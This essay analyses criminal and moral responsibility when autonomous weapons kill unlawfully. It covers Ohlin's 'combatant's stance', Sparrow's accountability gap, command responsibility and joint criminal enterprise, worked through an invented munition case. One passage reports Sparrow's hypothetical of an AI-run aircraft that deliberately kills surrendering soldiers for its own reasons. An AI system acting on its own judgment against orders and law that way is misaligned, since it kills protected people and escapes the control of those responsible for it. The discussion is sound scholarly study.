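# Jens David Ohlin on criminal responsibility and the accountability gap for autonomous weapons

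## What must be proved to convict someone for an autonomous weapon's killing

In his 2016 article "The Combatant's Stance", Jens David Ohlin, an American scholar of criminal law and the laws of war, addresses the worry that an autonomous weapon, which picks and attacks its own targets, might kill unlawfully and leave nobody to hold responsible. He argues that a military commander can be guilty of a war crime committed through the machine, whatever people conclude about the machine's own agency. He concedes that many of these cases will depend on the commander's recklessness, which international criminal law handles badly.

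Two of Ohlin's other writings are relevant to the argument. In "Targeting and the Concept of Intent" (2013), which is about targeting in general, he asks what it takes to attack civilians *intentionally*, a question that is harder to answer when a machine does the aiming. "Autonomous Weapons and Reactive Attitudes" (2021) draws on the philosopher P.F. Strawson's work on resentment, gratitude and similar feelings people have in response to one another's conduct. Ohlin argues there that humans may never fully stop having such feelings towards these weapons.

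### The weapon

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the working definition that Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022) adopted for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. No treaty defines the term, and Gaeta and Bo, in their *Introduction* to a 2024 journal issue on the subject, cite a count of at least twelve definitions.

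An autonomous weapon has a target profile, a set of features that its sensors and software can recognise, such as the outline and heat of a tank. It strikes when something in its surroundings matches the profile. A human may be watching and able to call it off, but by default the weapon does not wait for human approval. The person who activates it therefore may not know exactly what it will hit, or where, or when. A rifleman at least knows which man he is shooting at, and much of the legal difficulty comes from that difference.

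### Malfunctions, unlawful attacks and war crimes

When an autonomous weapon kills civilians, the killing may well not be a war crime. A malfunction occurs when a machine does something its makers did not design it to do. An unlawful attack is one that breaks international humanitarian law, the rules on how armies may fight. A war crime is a serious breach of those rules for which a court can punish an individual. A malfunction and an unlawful attack can each happen without the other. For example, a guided bomb with a jammed fin can drift into a house without anyone having broken the law, and a weapon in perfect working order can carry out a massacre.

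A state can also break the rules without any of its soldiers committing a crime. Bo and colleagues explain that the general law of state responsibility does not require the state's agent to have been at fault, although a particular rule may. In their example, an officer who fails to take the precaution of verifying a target may well breach humanitarian law, but the war crimes provisions do not make that failure a crime in itself.

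The American attack on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in October 2015 shows why breaches of humanitarian law, recklessness and international crimes have to be considered separately, though humans did all the aiming. Ohlin reviewed the Pentagon's report on the attack in *Was the Kunduz Hospital Attack a War Crime?*, a post on the law blog Opinio Juris. The gunship's targeting system directed the crew to an empty field, so they looked for the right building by eye and chose the wrong one. Headquarters did not check the coordinates against its list of protected sites. Forty-two people died. The military disciplined sixteen Americans administratively and charged none. One commenter on the post read the Pentagon's report as finding breaches of humanitarian law, apart from any crime. Ohlin thought that a prosecutor could make out an initial case of recklessness, but not that the attack fell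 under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court and defines the crimes it can try.

Scholars also disagree about what counts as an "unlawful attack". In the issue that Gaeta and Bo edited, Abhimanyu Jain argues that hitting a forbidden target through a reasonable and honest mistake does not violate the ban on attacking civilians. The editors are not persuaded, because the ban has express exceptions, such as for civilians who take part in the fighting, but none for mistakes. Their reading seems to fit the wording better. The answer matters less in a criminal trial, because a person who honestly takes civilians for soldiers does not mean to attack civilians, whether or not the attack was lawful.

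### Act, link and state of mind

To win a conviction, a prosecutor must prove a prohibited act, a link between the accused and that act, and the state of mind that the crime requires (*mens rea*). Bo and colleagues note that machines cannot bear criminal responsibility under current law, so the accused must be human.

The act that must be proved depends on the treaty. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, treats an unlawful attack as a war crime only if it kills or injures civilians. The Rome Statute has no such condition for the crime of attacking civilians, so directing the attack is enough. Under the Protocol, the prosecutor must therefore show that the attack caused the deaths, which may be hard if no one can reconstruct how the weapon's software reached its decision.

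The link requires more than causation. The commander's order helped to cause the deaths, but so did the work of whoever fitted the battery. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) usefully distinguishes causation, a chain of facts, from attribution, a judgement about who ought to bear legal responsibility. But it then makes attribution depend on intent, knowledge or recklessness, which conflates the link with the state of mind. The two are better kept separate, because the soldier who presses the button has the closest possible link to a killing but may have no guilty mind, and someone with a guilty mind may have had no part in it. Several legal doctrines can establish the link, from ordering a crime to failing to prevent one, but some fit autonomous weapons better than others.

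Criminal law ranks states of mind, with purpose (*dolus directus*) at the top. Purpose means wanting to bring about a result, as when a man poisons his uncle's tea because he wants the uncle dead. Next comes knowledge (*dolus indirectus*), which means being practically certain that a result will follow, without necessarily wanting it. For example, the owner of a cargo plane who blows it up in mid-air for the insurance money may have no wish to kill the pilot, but he is practically certain that the pilot will die.

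Recklessness means knowingly taking a substantial and unjustified risk. For example, a driver who is late for dinner overtakes on a blind bend, hoping that nothing is coming. Negligence means failing to notice a risk that a reasonably careful person would have noticed, as when a driver reverses out of a garage without looking and it never occurs to him that a child might be behind the car.

Civil-law countries, which include most of continental Europe, have a further category, *dolus eventualis*, in which a person foresees a possible harm and accepts it. Some lawyers treat it as equal to recklessness and others place it slightly higher. Lawyers also disagree about whether it can count as "intention". According to Bo and colleagues, negligence is not enough for a war crime under either the Protocol or the Rome Statute, although some states punish certain negligent war crimes under their own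 law.

### The two rules and the two crimes

Two rules of humanitarian law govern whom an army may kill. The principle of distinction allows attacks to be directed at military targets but never at civilians. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the principle also forbids attacks that are "indiscriminate in nature", which people often forget. The principle of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians who are not its target is excessive compared with the military advantage.

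Humanitarian law tolerates some civilian deaths, including deaths that the attacker foresees. In an example from the discussion under Ohlin's Kunduz post, ten important enemy fighters are in an apartment, and the only available way to attack them is practically certain to kill one civilian there too. The attack is lawful if that death is not excessive. Ohlin thinks a good deal depends on keeping the two rules separate. In the abstract of his 2013 article, which the same blog reprinted in *Ohlin on Targeting and the Concept of Intent* (2013), he writes that the difference between terrorists who kill civilians deliberately and lawful combatants who foresee collateral damage is at stake.

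Criminal law adopts these rules and punishes individuals who break them, as Ohlin explained in an earlier post, *Targeting and the Concept of “Intent”* (2012). The Rome Statute has one crime for each rule. The first, in article 8(2)(b)(i), is "intentionally directing attacks against the civilian population as such", or against individual civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting. The court's Elements of Crimes, a companion document, requires proof that the accused directed an attack, that its object was in fact civilians, and that the accused intended civilians to be its object.

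The second crime, in article 8(2)(b)(iv), is launching an attack "in the knowledge that such attack will cause" incidental loss of civilian life, injury to civilians, damage to civilian objects or severe damage to the environment, where the harm would be "clearly excessive" in relation to the overall military advantage the attacker anticipates. The drafters of the Rome Statute set a higher bar than the matching provision of Additional Protocol I, which requires only that the harm be "excessive" and does not include the word "overall".

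The first crime is the more natural charge when a weapon mistakes civilians for fighters, because the weapon targets the people it kills. The second fits when a weapon correctly identifies a fighter but also kills a dozen people nearby. A prosecutor might try to count expected misidentifications as incidental loss, but would have to prove that the commander knew the loss would occur and that it would be clearly excessive.

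### An invented case

The following case is invented. Two states are at war, and a commander orders an autonomous munition released over a town where enemy fighters are hiding. A deployer, here a junior officer, activates it. Some months earlier a programmer built its target recogniser, the software that sorts the people in view of its cameras into fighters and civilians. The munition circles over a crowded street, classes four people as fighters and kills them. All four were civilians. What the commander had in mind can vary:

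- (A) The commander wants civilians killed, and picked this munition because it can be relied on to take them for fighters.
- (B) The commander would rather it hit only fighters, but is practically certain that it will target civilians. It has been classing anyone with a long tool as a rifleman all week, and this is harvest time.
- (C) The commander knows that tests showed 1 misidentification in 20 in crowded streets, and goes ahead.
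- (D) Testing was sound, and nobody could reasonably have foreseen the failure.

No one doubts that both treaties cover version A, which is purpose. Bo and colleagues hold that the treaties also cover version B, which is knowledge. The blogger who introduced Ohlin's 2013 abstract on Opinio Juris agreed that knowledge is enough, but described Ohlin as "more agnostic" on the point.

Version C is recklessness if the risk was unjustified, which would depend on the attack's expected benefit and on whether the commander could have waited for the street to empty. It also matters how many attacks the commander launches. If 1 in 20 of the people whom the munition classifies as fighters are civilians, and the errors are independent, four attacks carry about a 19 per cent chance of killing at least one civilian by mistake, and sixty carry about a 95 per cent chance. A commander who releases enough of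 these munitions therefore moves from Version C towards Version B, even though the test result stays the same. Bo and colleagues think a user who foresaw the risk and went ahead could be convicted under Additional Protocol I but perhaps not under the Rome Statute.

In version D there is nothing to charge the commander with. A commander who never bothered to open a worrying test report would be negligent, and would fall between C and D.

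A court would have to ask the same questions separately about the deployer and the programmer. In version C the programmer probably knows the error rate as well, but the deployer may never have heard of it. A prosecutor also can't prove a guilty mind by combining what three people knew if each knew only a part that looked harmless.

### The accountability gap

Proponents of the accountability-gap claim argue that an autonomous weapon can kill unlawfully even when no human involved had the state of mind, or the connection to the killing, that responsibility requires. They say that no person can then justly or legally be held responsible.

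The philosopher Robert Sparrow makes a moral form of the claim, which Schieman summarises in *The Soldier's Share* as harm "for which no one could reasonably be blamed", and Human Rights Watch makes a legal one. As a point about the commander's state of mind, the claim applies mainly to version D, hardly to B, and not to A. In *War Torts*, Crootof (2016) imagines an autonomous weapon sinking a cruise ship or bringing down a passenger jet without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, and concludes that no one would be criminally liable under existing international law.

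Version C is contested. *War Torts* allows for prosecuting someone who recklessly deploys a weapon in an urban area when it cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. On that view, most of the gap lies in version D. If the Rome Statute excludes recklessness, as Ohlin believes, then C also falls into the gap, at least before the International Criminal Court. C seems to be the more common case, because armies test their weapons and the tests produce error rates.

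The line between C and D is not fixed either. According to Justice in Conflict, Crootof also argues that more complex autonomous weapons are more likely to behave unpredictably. A commander who knows that a weapon is unpredictable and still releases it over a town is aware of a risk, so the case is version C, even though it may seem closer to D because nobody foresaw the particular failure.

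## Whether the machine's apparent agency relieves the humans of blame

The munition in the invented case kills civilians because its software misclassifies them. In *Killer Robots* (2007), Sparrow imagines an aircraft, run by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine acts with full knowledge of the situation and for its own reasons. It may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or it may want revenge for robots that the enemy destroyed. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom we should try when the pilot is a machine.

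Sparrow's argument therefore needs a stronger kind of autonomy than the definition of an autonomous weapon requires. He accepts that the autonomous weapons that existed when he wrote were morally like other long-range weapons that may go astray. His argument is about future machines that act on something like beliefs, desires and values, and revise them through experience.

### Sparrow's three candidates

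Sparrow starts from the premise that a war can be fought justly only if someone is answerable for the deaths in it, especially civilian deaths. He means morally and legally answerable, which requires more than having caused a death. Part of his reason is respect. He writes that an army treats people like vermin when it kills them without anyone answering for the decision, and it also leaves their families with no account of who killed them or why. He also argues that if nobody could identify the culprits, war crimes prosecutions would collapse and armies would behave worse. He accepts that sometimes nobody is to blame for an accident in war. But he objects to weapons whose nature makes it *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

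The programmers are to blame if they were negligent. But they may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army took on the risk by using it. A machine that learns may also make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

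The commander looks like a better candidate for blame. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire is responsible for shells that land in the wrong place, because he accepted that risk when he gave the order. Sparrow agrees that this reasoning may work for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he thinks autonomy must involve more than unpredictability, since armies expect smart weapons to be more reliable than dumb ones. A truly autonomous weapon chooses its own target. The officer's orders influence that choice without determining it, and the more the machine determines the choice, the less fair it is to blame the officer, until blaming him is not fair at all.

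The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow ties moral responsibility to punishment, and he assumes that punishment must make the offender suffer. An army could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or send electric shocks through its sensors, but none of this would count as punishment unless the robot's suffering could move us to sympathy. We would also have to feel that we had seriously wronged the robot if it later turned out to be innocent. Sparrow doubts that any machine will ever meet this test. One that did would be a moral person, and sending it to die in place of a human soldier would defeat the purpose of building it.

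Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to an army of child soldiers. A ten-year-old with a rifle makes real decisions, so the adults who sent him do not control what he does, yet he is too young to grasp the full moral weight of killing and we cannot properly punish him. This problem remains even if the child is reliable. Sparrow remarks that a child assassin might be a surer way to kill a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height. He expects autonomous weapons to become too independent for us to attribute their acts to the people who sent them, while still being unable to answer for those acts themselves.

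Sparrow therefore argues that using such weapons is wrong because it is unfair either to the victims, if nobody answers for their deaths, or to the officer, if he has to answer for something he could not control. He concedes that an army can insist on holding the officer responsible, but objects that doing so may be unjust. His moral objection would remain even if a legislature closed the legal gap by making officers liable for whatever their weapons do.

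In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens try to answer the complaint about fairness. They agree that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war, and propose a "blank check" in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility in advance for what the robots do. Blaming a volunteer is less unfair, but the proposal fails as a basis for criminal conviction because accepting responsibility months earlier is not a state of mind about a particular killing.

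### The combatant's stance

Ohlin considers the machine from the position of a soldier fighting it. Suppose a tracked robot stops short of a bridge, waits, and then sends a small drone along the far bank. The opposing soldier has no access to its code and would have no time to read it. He can predict its next move only by asking what it is trying to do and what it believes about the situation. He might conclude that it thinks the bridge is mined and wants another way across. Ohlin calls this approach the combatant's stance. In his 2016 article, he argues that soldiers facing a sophisticated autonomous weapon have to adopt it because they cannot understand the weapon's strategic behaviour without ascribing mental states to it.

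The idea is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting what something will do by assuming that it has beliefs and desires and acts sensibly on them. In one of Dennett's examples, a person playing against a chess computer could in principle predict its moves from the physics of its circuits or from its program, but does much better by assuming that it wants to win and can see a good move. Dennett also argued that having beliefs is nothing more than being reliably predictable in this way. Even if he was right, having beliefs and desires in this sense does not make a chess computer morally responsible for anything.

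Ohlin's claim about interpretation therefore leaves open whether the machine is a moral agent, something we could properly blame. It also matters who is interpreting the machine. The soldier at the bridge has little else to go on, while the commander who sent the robot may have its test results, its settings and a record of its behavior last week. A court trying to establish what the commander foresaw would look at those.

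Ohlin's key claim for criminal law is that the commander can be liable whether or not the machine is itself culpable. He finds the legal framework for this at Nuremberg and in later tribunals, but the claim is plausible even without those precedents. If the machine is not culpable, a commander who uses it to kill civilians is in much the same position as one who uses a bomb. If it is culpable, the commander and the machine are both responsible for the killing, as two humans often are. A man who pays an assassin to shoot his business partner cannot defend himself by arguing that the assassin was an adult who could have refused.

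Ohlin does not mention Sparrow in the article's abstract, but their positions conflict here. Sparrow holds that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. As a general rule this seems false, because the assassin is fully autonomous and whoever sent him is still responsible. The comparison with parents does not support the rule either. Parents are not usually responsible for what their adult children do, but a mother who gives her adult son a pistol and his target's address is responsible for the killing too.

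Sparrow would still say, more narrowly, that the aircraft killed the surrendering soldiers on purpose and that nobody answers for it. The man who hired the assassin wanted his partner dead, but the officer who sent out the aircraft may have given a lawful order, using a weapon that had passed every test, with no reason to expect a massacre. If so, his state of mind is the same as in version D of the invented case, and a criminal court should acquit him. Ohlin's argument prevents the officer from using the machine's agency as an excuse, but it does not show that he had a guilty mind.

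How much the accountability gap matters depends partly on how often autonomous weapons commit war crimes. If they regularly massacre prisoners, commanders will find out, and a commander who sends one out anyway is at fault. If they do so very rarely, the massacres start to resemble the accidents that Sparrow is willing to tolerate. Sparrow could answer that he is counting all of the weapon's killings, including the lawful ones, and that no person chose the victim in any of them. But that is an objection to letting machines choose whom to kill, and it would apply even if they never committed a war crime.

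Seumas Miller (2025), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, thinks that politicians and commanders are morally responsible for the unjust harm a weapon causes if they deployed it when they knew, or should have known, that it might behave unpredictably and cause massive loss of life. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. Miller concludes that there is arguably no moral responsibility gap, but he treats a legal gap as a separate question. He is right to separate them, because a commander who *should* have known but did not is merely negligent, which is enough for moral blame but not for a war crime under the Rome Statute.

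### Green's share of the blame

Schieman replies to Sparrow that soldiers fight for the ends of a political community, so if people act autonomously only when their ends are strictly their own, no soldier has ever acted autonomously. In war, he argues, the soldiers who kill always share responsibility with the commanders who direct them.

Schieman's main example is Steven Green, an American private in Iraq. Green and three others left their post to rape and murder a fourteen-year-old girl, Abeer Qassim Hamzah al-Janabi, and Green shot her parents and her six-year-old sister. The army had overlooked a criminal record to let him enlist. Before the murders, he had told a psychiatrist, the brigade chaplain and his battalion commander that he wanted to kill, and he had listed killing Iraqis as his only interest on a mental health form. Schieman thinks the leaders who kept Green on duty were morally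 to blame, even if they were only negligent, and that their blame is more or less independent of Green's.

This is close to a moral version of Ohlin's claim about criminal liability. But when Schieman discusses autonomous weapons, he gives the machine less standing than Green did. Drawing on the scholar Heather Roff, he distinguishes autonomy as self-government, which machines lack, from autonomy as the delegated power to carry out a task. A weapon can have a great deal of delegated power and still be a tool, and the people who delegated that power are morally responsible for what it does.

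I think Sparrow's best answer would be that the Green case has a guilty party that the robot case lacks.

Green's officers were to blame for leaving him on duty, and Green was to blame for the murders. If a machine had been in his place, the officers would be just as much to blame, but nobody would bear the murderer's share. The officers might also get no warning, because a weapon that later kills prisoners may have performed perfectly in every test, whereas Green had told people what he wanted to do.

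Schieman can reply that a tool has no share of the blame, so no share goes unassigned. When a man fires a rifle into a crowd, nobody assigns part of the blame to the rifle. The disagreement then comes down to whether a machine can be more than a tool without being a person. Miller grants that such weapons can be causally responsible for a death, as a volcano can, but denies that they can be morally responsible for anything. Sparrow thinks child soldiers show that there is a middle ground. They may show that, but they don't show that the adults escape blame. If a warlord gave rifles to ten-year-olds and sent them into a village, few people would blame him less for the deaths because the children had made their own decisions, and most would blame him more.

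Criminal law can largely avoid this dispute. A court judges the person on trial, and no rule requires the convictions to account for all the blame.

It may be misleading to picture the machine as acting alone. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) argues that AI in targeting works through human decisions, within a network of crewed and uncrewed systems, which makes human errors increasingly hard to separate from machine errors. Sparrow anticipated part of this argument in 2007, when he described a fighter pilot who makes the final decision on whether to fire but sees only icons that a computer has already sorted into friend and foe. Treating the weapon as part of a human organisation makes it harder to shift the blame to the machine. But it also divides the decision among people who each knew only some of the facts, and a theory of shared moral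 responsibility can accommodate that more easily than a criminal trial can.

### Respect and resentment

Sparrow later based his case on a different argument. In *Robots and Respect* (2016), he argues that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy. The strongest version of this argument works only if the robot itself does the killing. If the robot is just the means by which the person who gave the order kills, Sparrow accepts that the argument depends on an essentially conventional idea of what respect requires, though he still thinks the case is strong enough to support a ban. This concession brings him closer to Ohlin, whose defendant is a commander who kills by means of a machine.

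Conventions about respect depend on how people react to being attacked by a robot, which Ohlin considers in *Autonomous Weapons and Reactive Attitudes*. Strawson distinguished between resenting, thanking and forgiving people, as we do in ordinary dealings, and viewing them with detachment, as a doctor might view a delirious patient. Ohlin describes autonomous weapons as ultimately deterministic, but he expects soldiers and policymakers to find detachment harder as the weapons' behaviour becomes more complex. Enemy fighters and civilians may come to resent the machines as if they were free agents.

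This matters for a common argument for autonomous weapons, that they would reduce collateral damage in campaigns against insurgents. Ohlin doubts that local people would necessarily react less strongly to a detached and calculating machine. He notes that any use of lethal force causes some resentment, and concludes that autonomous weapons are an unreliable way to reduce it.

Resenting a machine does not make it guilty. A follower of Strawson might disagree, because Strawson thought that our practice of holding people responsible rests on feelings like resentment and needs no deeper justification. On that view, a machine we can't help resenting may be responsible to that extent. But Strawson also observed that we tend to let go of resentment when we learn that the offender was a small child or out of his mind, and Ohlin treats resentment of a weapon as failing to reflect what the weapon is.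 In a criminal court, a village's hatred of a drone is not evidence of what the commander knew when he launched it, and it does not give him a defence.

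## How a commander, deployer or programmer can be tied to the killing

In his 2016 article, Ohlin argues that Nuremberg and later tribunals established the basic framework for holding a commander liable. Those tribunals had to decide when a defendant who let a metaphorical machine run, such as a concentration camp, was guilty of its crimes. Such a defendant is usually described as a cog in the machine. Ohlin thinks the law must now move from metaphorical machines to literal ones.

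### The camp trials

In November 1945, an American military court began trying Martin Gottfried Weiss, a former commandant of the Dachau concentration camp, and thirty-nine others from the camp system. It convicted all forty. The prosecutors had to show that the camp ran an organised system of killing and ill-treatment, that each defendant knew what kind of system it was, and that each had taken some part in enforcing it. They did not have to show who had killed which prisoner.

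This approach would help a prosecutor who cannot reconstruct why a munition fired at one particular man. It might be enough to prove that the accused knew what the munition was doing and helped to keep it in use. The comparison works well for version B of the invented case, where the munition has been classifying farmers as riflemen all week. It works less well for version C, because Dachau's system was itself criminal, whereas armies normally buy munitions to hit lawful targets. Knowing that a munition errs 1 time in 20 is therefore different from knowing that a camp starves its inmates.

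A camp, unlike an autonomous weapon, consists of people, so a court could also try whoever beat or shot each victim. *Mind the Gap* (2015), a report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, stresses this difference. It quotes the Nuremberg judgment's statement that international crimes are "committed by men, not by abstract entities", and adds that robots are not men. But the Nuremberg judges were explaining why people could not escape responsibility by blaming a state. That reasoning supports Ohlin, since a commander should not be able to do so by blaming a munition either.

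### Indirect perpetration

Indirect perpetration means committing a crime as a principal by using someone or something else to carry it out. In the textbook case, a doctor hands a nurse a syringe of poison and says it is medicine. The doctor is guilty of murder even though the nurse gives the injection. A prosecutor must prove that the accused controlled whoever carried out the crime and had the state of mind that the crime requires.

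Article 25 of the Rome Statute covers a person who commits a crime "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". Judges at the International Criminal Court have applied this to leaders of organisations whose members carry out orders almost automatically, because the leaders can replace anyone who refuses. In the Katanga case in 2008, they compared such a subordinate to a gear in a giant machine.

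An actual machine is not "another person" on any ordinary reading. Article 22 also requires judges to construe the definition of a crime strictly and not extend it by analogy. A prosecutor could argue that this rule governs only the definitions of crimes and leaves judges freer in interpreting the doctrines that link people to them, but it would be risky to rest a case on that argument.

A prosecutor will rarely need this. In the invented case, the commander acts through a person, the deployer. If the deployer doesn't know that the munition will pick out civilians, he is like the nurse, and the commander in version A commits the crime through him. If the deployer does know, both can be guilty. If the commander launches the munition himself, he commits the crime directly, as he would by firing a mortar.

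This supports Ohlin's claim that the machine's moral status doesn't matter to the commander's liability, at least if the machine is either a tool or a person. The difficult case is a machine that is neither, which Sparrow illustrated with child soldiers. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories on which a strike by a sufficiently intelligent weapon would be the weapon's own act. A defence lawyer could use such a theory to argue that the commander merely released something that acted on its own. The prosecutor could answer that the two crimes in the Rome Statute consist of *directing* or *launching* an attack, and that the commander did this by ordering the release.

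Human Rights Watch sees the commander's position differently. If the robot is treated as a soldier, the commander did not order its particular actions. If it is treated as an ordinary weapon, its operator probably did not foresee the civilian deaths. Either way, the person is responsible at most for the decision to deploy it, and is guilty only if that decision amounted to an intention to commit a crime. But Human Rights Watch concedes in a footnote that a robot's independent choice of targets would not absolve someone who had that intention. It therefore agrees with Ohlin about version A, and the machine's independence matters less to their disagreement than it first appears.

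Control is harder to establish in version C. The commander decides where the munition flies and for how long, but he does not decide whom it hits, and he would prefer it to hit no civilians. He is hardly using it to kill civilians in the way the doctor uses the nurse. It may be more natural to charge him with directing the attack himself, though his intent would still be in question.

The deployer has the closest physical link to the killing, because he activates the munition, but he usually has the weakest guilty mind. A junior officer who has seen no test results and is ordered to attack enemy fighters has no reason to think he is attacking civilians. If he watched the munition shoot farmers yesterday and launches it over the same fields today, his position is much closer to the commander's in version B. A superior's order would not excuse him if he knew it was unlawful.

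### Joint criminal enterprise

Joint criminal enterprise holds members of a common criminal plan responsible for crimes committed under it. The appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal set out the doctrine in the Duško Tadić case in 1999, drawing on the Dachau trial among others. The prosecutor must prove that several people shared a plan that involved a crime, and that the accused contributed to the plan.

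Suppose the commander and the programmer in version A agree that the recogniser should label civilians as fighters. Both are guilty under the doctrine, even if only the commander chooses the street. The deployer is not a member of the enterprise if he knows nothing of the plan. The munition can't be a member because it can't agree to anything, and a commander who acts alone with a machine has therefore not formed an enterprise. In version C, the people involved share a lawful plan to kill enemy fighters, so there is no criminal plan to join.

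Under an extended form of the doctrine, known as JCE III, a participant in a criminal plan is also guilty of a crime outside it if that crime was a natural and foreseeable consequence of the plan and he willingly took the risk. Tadić belonged to an armed group that set out to drive non-Serbs from their homes. Five men died in the village of Jaskići. Nobody proved that Tadić had killed any of them, but the judges convicted him because killings were a foreseeable result of the plan.

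Ohlin can't easily use JCE III to argue for convicting commanders of killings that they foresaw but did not want, because he has long opposed it. In "Three Conceptual Problems with the Doctrine of Joint Criminal Enterprise" (2007), he criticised liability for merely foreseeable crimes. In *Joint Intentions to Commit International Crimes* (2011), he urged international courts to eliminate JCE III, because it does not fit the theory behind the rest of the doctrine. On his account, joint criminal enterprise depends on the members' joint intentions, which the original doctrine relied on but barely analysed. Tadić may have jointly intended to expel the villagers, but foreseeing that somebody might murder them is not the same as jointly intending the murders.

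A defender of JCE III could reply that people who join an armed gang to drive people out of a village have little right to complain when they are blamed for what the gang does. That seems a good reason to punish them severely, but a weaker one for treating them all as murderers.

Joint criminal enterprise (JCE) would be of limited use against a lone commander, because even JCE III requires an underlying criminal plan and concerns crimes that other members of the group commit. The Rome Statute does not mention JCE by name. Its nearest provision covers people who contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, and judges at the International Criminal Court have developed a separate theory of co-perpetration based on control over the crime. Ohlin thinks that emphasising control to avoid analysing joint intentions was an overreaction. He would rather keep and repair JCE.

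### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes superiors liable for failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. In December 1945, an American military commission sentenced the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for failing to control troops who had massacred civilians in the Philippines. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander liable for a crime committed by forces under his effective control if the crime resulted from his failure to control them properly, he knew or should have known about it, and he did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within his power to prevent or repress it or to refer it to the authorities.

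The "should have known" test allows a commander to be convicted for negligence. The Yugoslavia tribunal used a stricter test, "had reason to know". Human Rights Watch explains that under this stricter test, the commander must already have had information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and is not liable merely for failing to seek it out. In the Bemba case in 2009, judges at the International Criminal Court read "should have known" as requiring commanders to take steps to find out what their forces are doing. A commander who left a worrying test report unopened might breach that duty, even though he never knowingly took a risk.

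However, article 28 applies only if the commander's forces commit a crime. Human Rights Watch argues that a robot cannot commit one because it cannot have the necessary state of mind, so its commander cannot be held responsible for a subordinate's crime. Ohlin's claim that the machine's culpability is irrelevant doesn't answer this serious objection, because it holds only for indirect perpetration. The doctor is liable as an indirect perpetrator whether or not the nurse is guilty, but under command responsibility the prosecutor has to prove the subordinate's guilt.

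Human Rights Watch raises further problems that would remain even if a court ignored that one. A commander might not know enough about the weapon to expect an unlawful attack. Human Rights Watch also asks whether one robot's crime would put him on notice about that robot only, or about every robot of the same model. The broader answer seems right, because robots running the same software will tend to make the same mistakes, while soldiers in the same platoon may have little in common.

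The commander may also be unable to stop an attack once it has begun, because the robot is too fast or communications have failed, and he can't punish a robot afterwards. But he could have kept the robot on the ground. Human Rights Watch acknowledges this in a footnote, and replies that grounding a weapon when no crime was foreseeable would defeat the purpose of having it. That is true, but if no crime was foreseeable, the commander was not at fault. The objection about control therefore adds little to the objection about knowledge.

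Command responsibility still applies to crimes by human subordinates. If a deployer has been deliberately sending munitions into crowds of civilians, and the commander should have noticed, the commander can be liable in the ordinary way. The doctrine can't make the commander liable in the hypothetical case because neither the deployer nor the munition has committed a crime.

### The programmer

Ohlin's claim is about military commanders, so the case against programmers needs a different source. Crootof accepts that a prosecutor could charge someone who intentionally programmed a weapon to commit a serious violation. If the programmer in the invented case secretly trained the recogniser to label civilians as fighters, he would be using both the deployer and the commander as the doctor uses the nurse, even though the commander outranked him.

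The programmer may have finished his work in peacetime, which might be a problem because the court's Elements of Crimes require the criminal conduct to take place in the context of an armed conflict. A prosecutor could answer that the crime takes place when the munition attacks, and that a bomb-maker is not innocent just because he set a long fuse. It is less clear how this argument would apply to a programmer who had no particular war in mind.

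Without such a plan, the programmer is hard to convict. Human Rights Watch thinks its analysis of direct responsibility applies equally to programmers and manufacturers, and adds that they may know less than the commander about the conditions the robot will face. The Rome Statute punishes accomplices only if they help for the purpose of facilitating the crime. A programmer who honestly reports an error rate of 1 in 20 has no such purpose, and disclosing that rate makes it easier to prove what the commander knew.

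A programmer who hides the error rate to save the contract is much more blameworthy, but he may also escape liability for a war crime. He does not want civilians to die, and the commander he deceived is innocent, so he may not have helped any guilty principal. His employer could have command responsibility for him only if he had committed a crime within the court's jurisdiction. National law might punish him for fraud or manslaughter, which are not war crimes.

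One person's mistake may also not be enough to explain the killing. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* argues that human and mechanical errors are likely to occur in linked series, and that accountability should cover the whole system. Human Rights Watch raises a related problem of evidence, which is that the operator and the programmers all give the robot something like orders, and each can blame the others. An inquiry into the whole system might find what caused the deaths without finding anyone who could be convicted.

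### Civil suits and the case for a ban

Human Rights Watch doubts that victims could do better by suing. It focuses on American law, partly because the United States has a reputation for being friendly to plaintiffs. Even there, the government is generally immune from suits over policy decisions, combat activities and events in foreign countries. After the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the courts barred claims against the government and the maker of the air-defence weapon.

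A contractor is also immune if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the contractor did not deliberately conceal a known danger. Even without that immunity, a victim would have to prove that the weapon was defective. A civilian's death does not prove a defect, because humanitarian law permits some incidental deaths and the weapon may have worked as designed. A no-fault scheme could pay victims without a trial, but Human Rights Watch objects that compensation without fault neither deters anyone nor assigns blame.

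It concludes that states should ban the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons by treaty, and that rules confining them to safe places probably would not hold. Supporters of cluster munitions used to argue that an army could lawfully fire them at a military target in an empty desert, but even generally responsible armies used them widely in populated areas.

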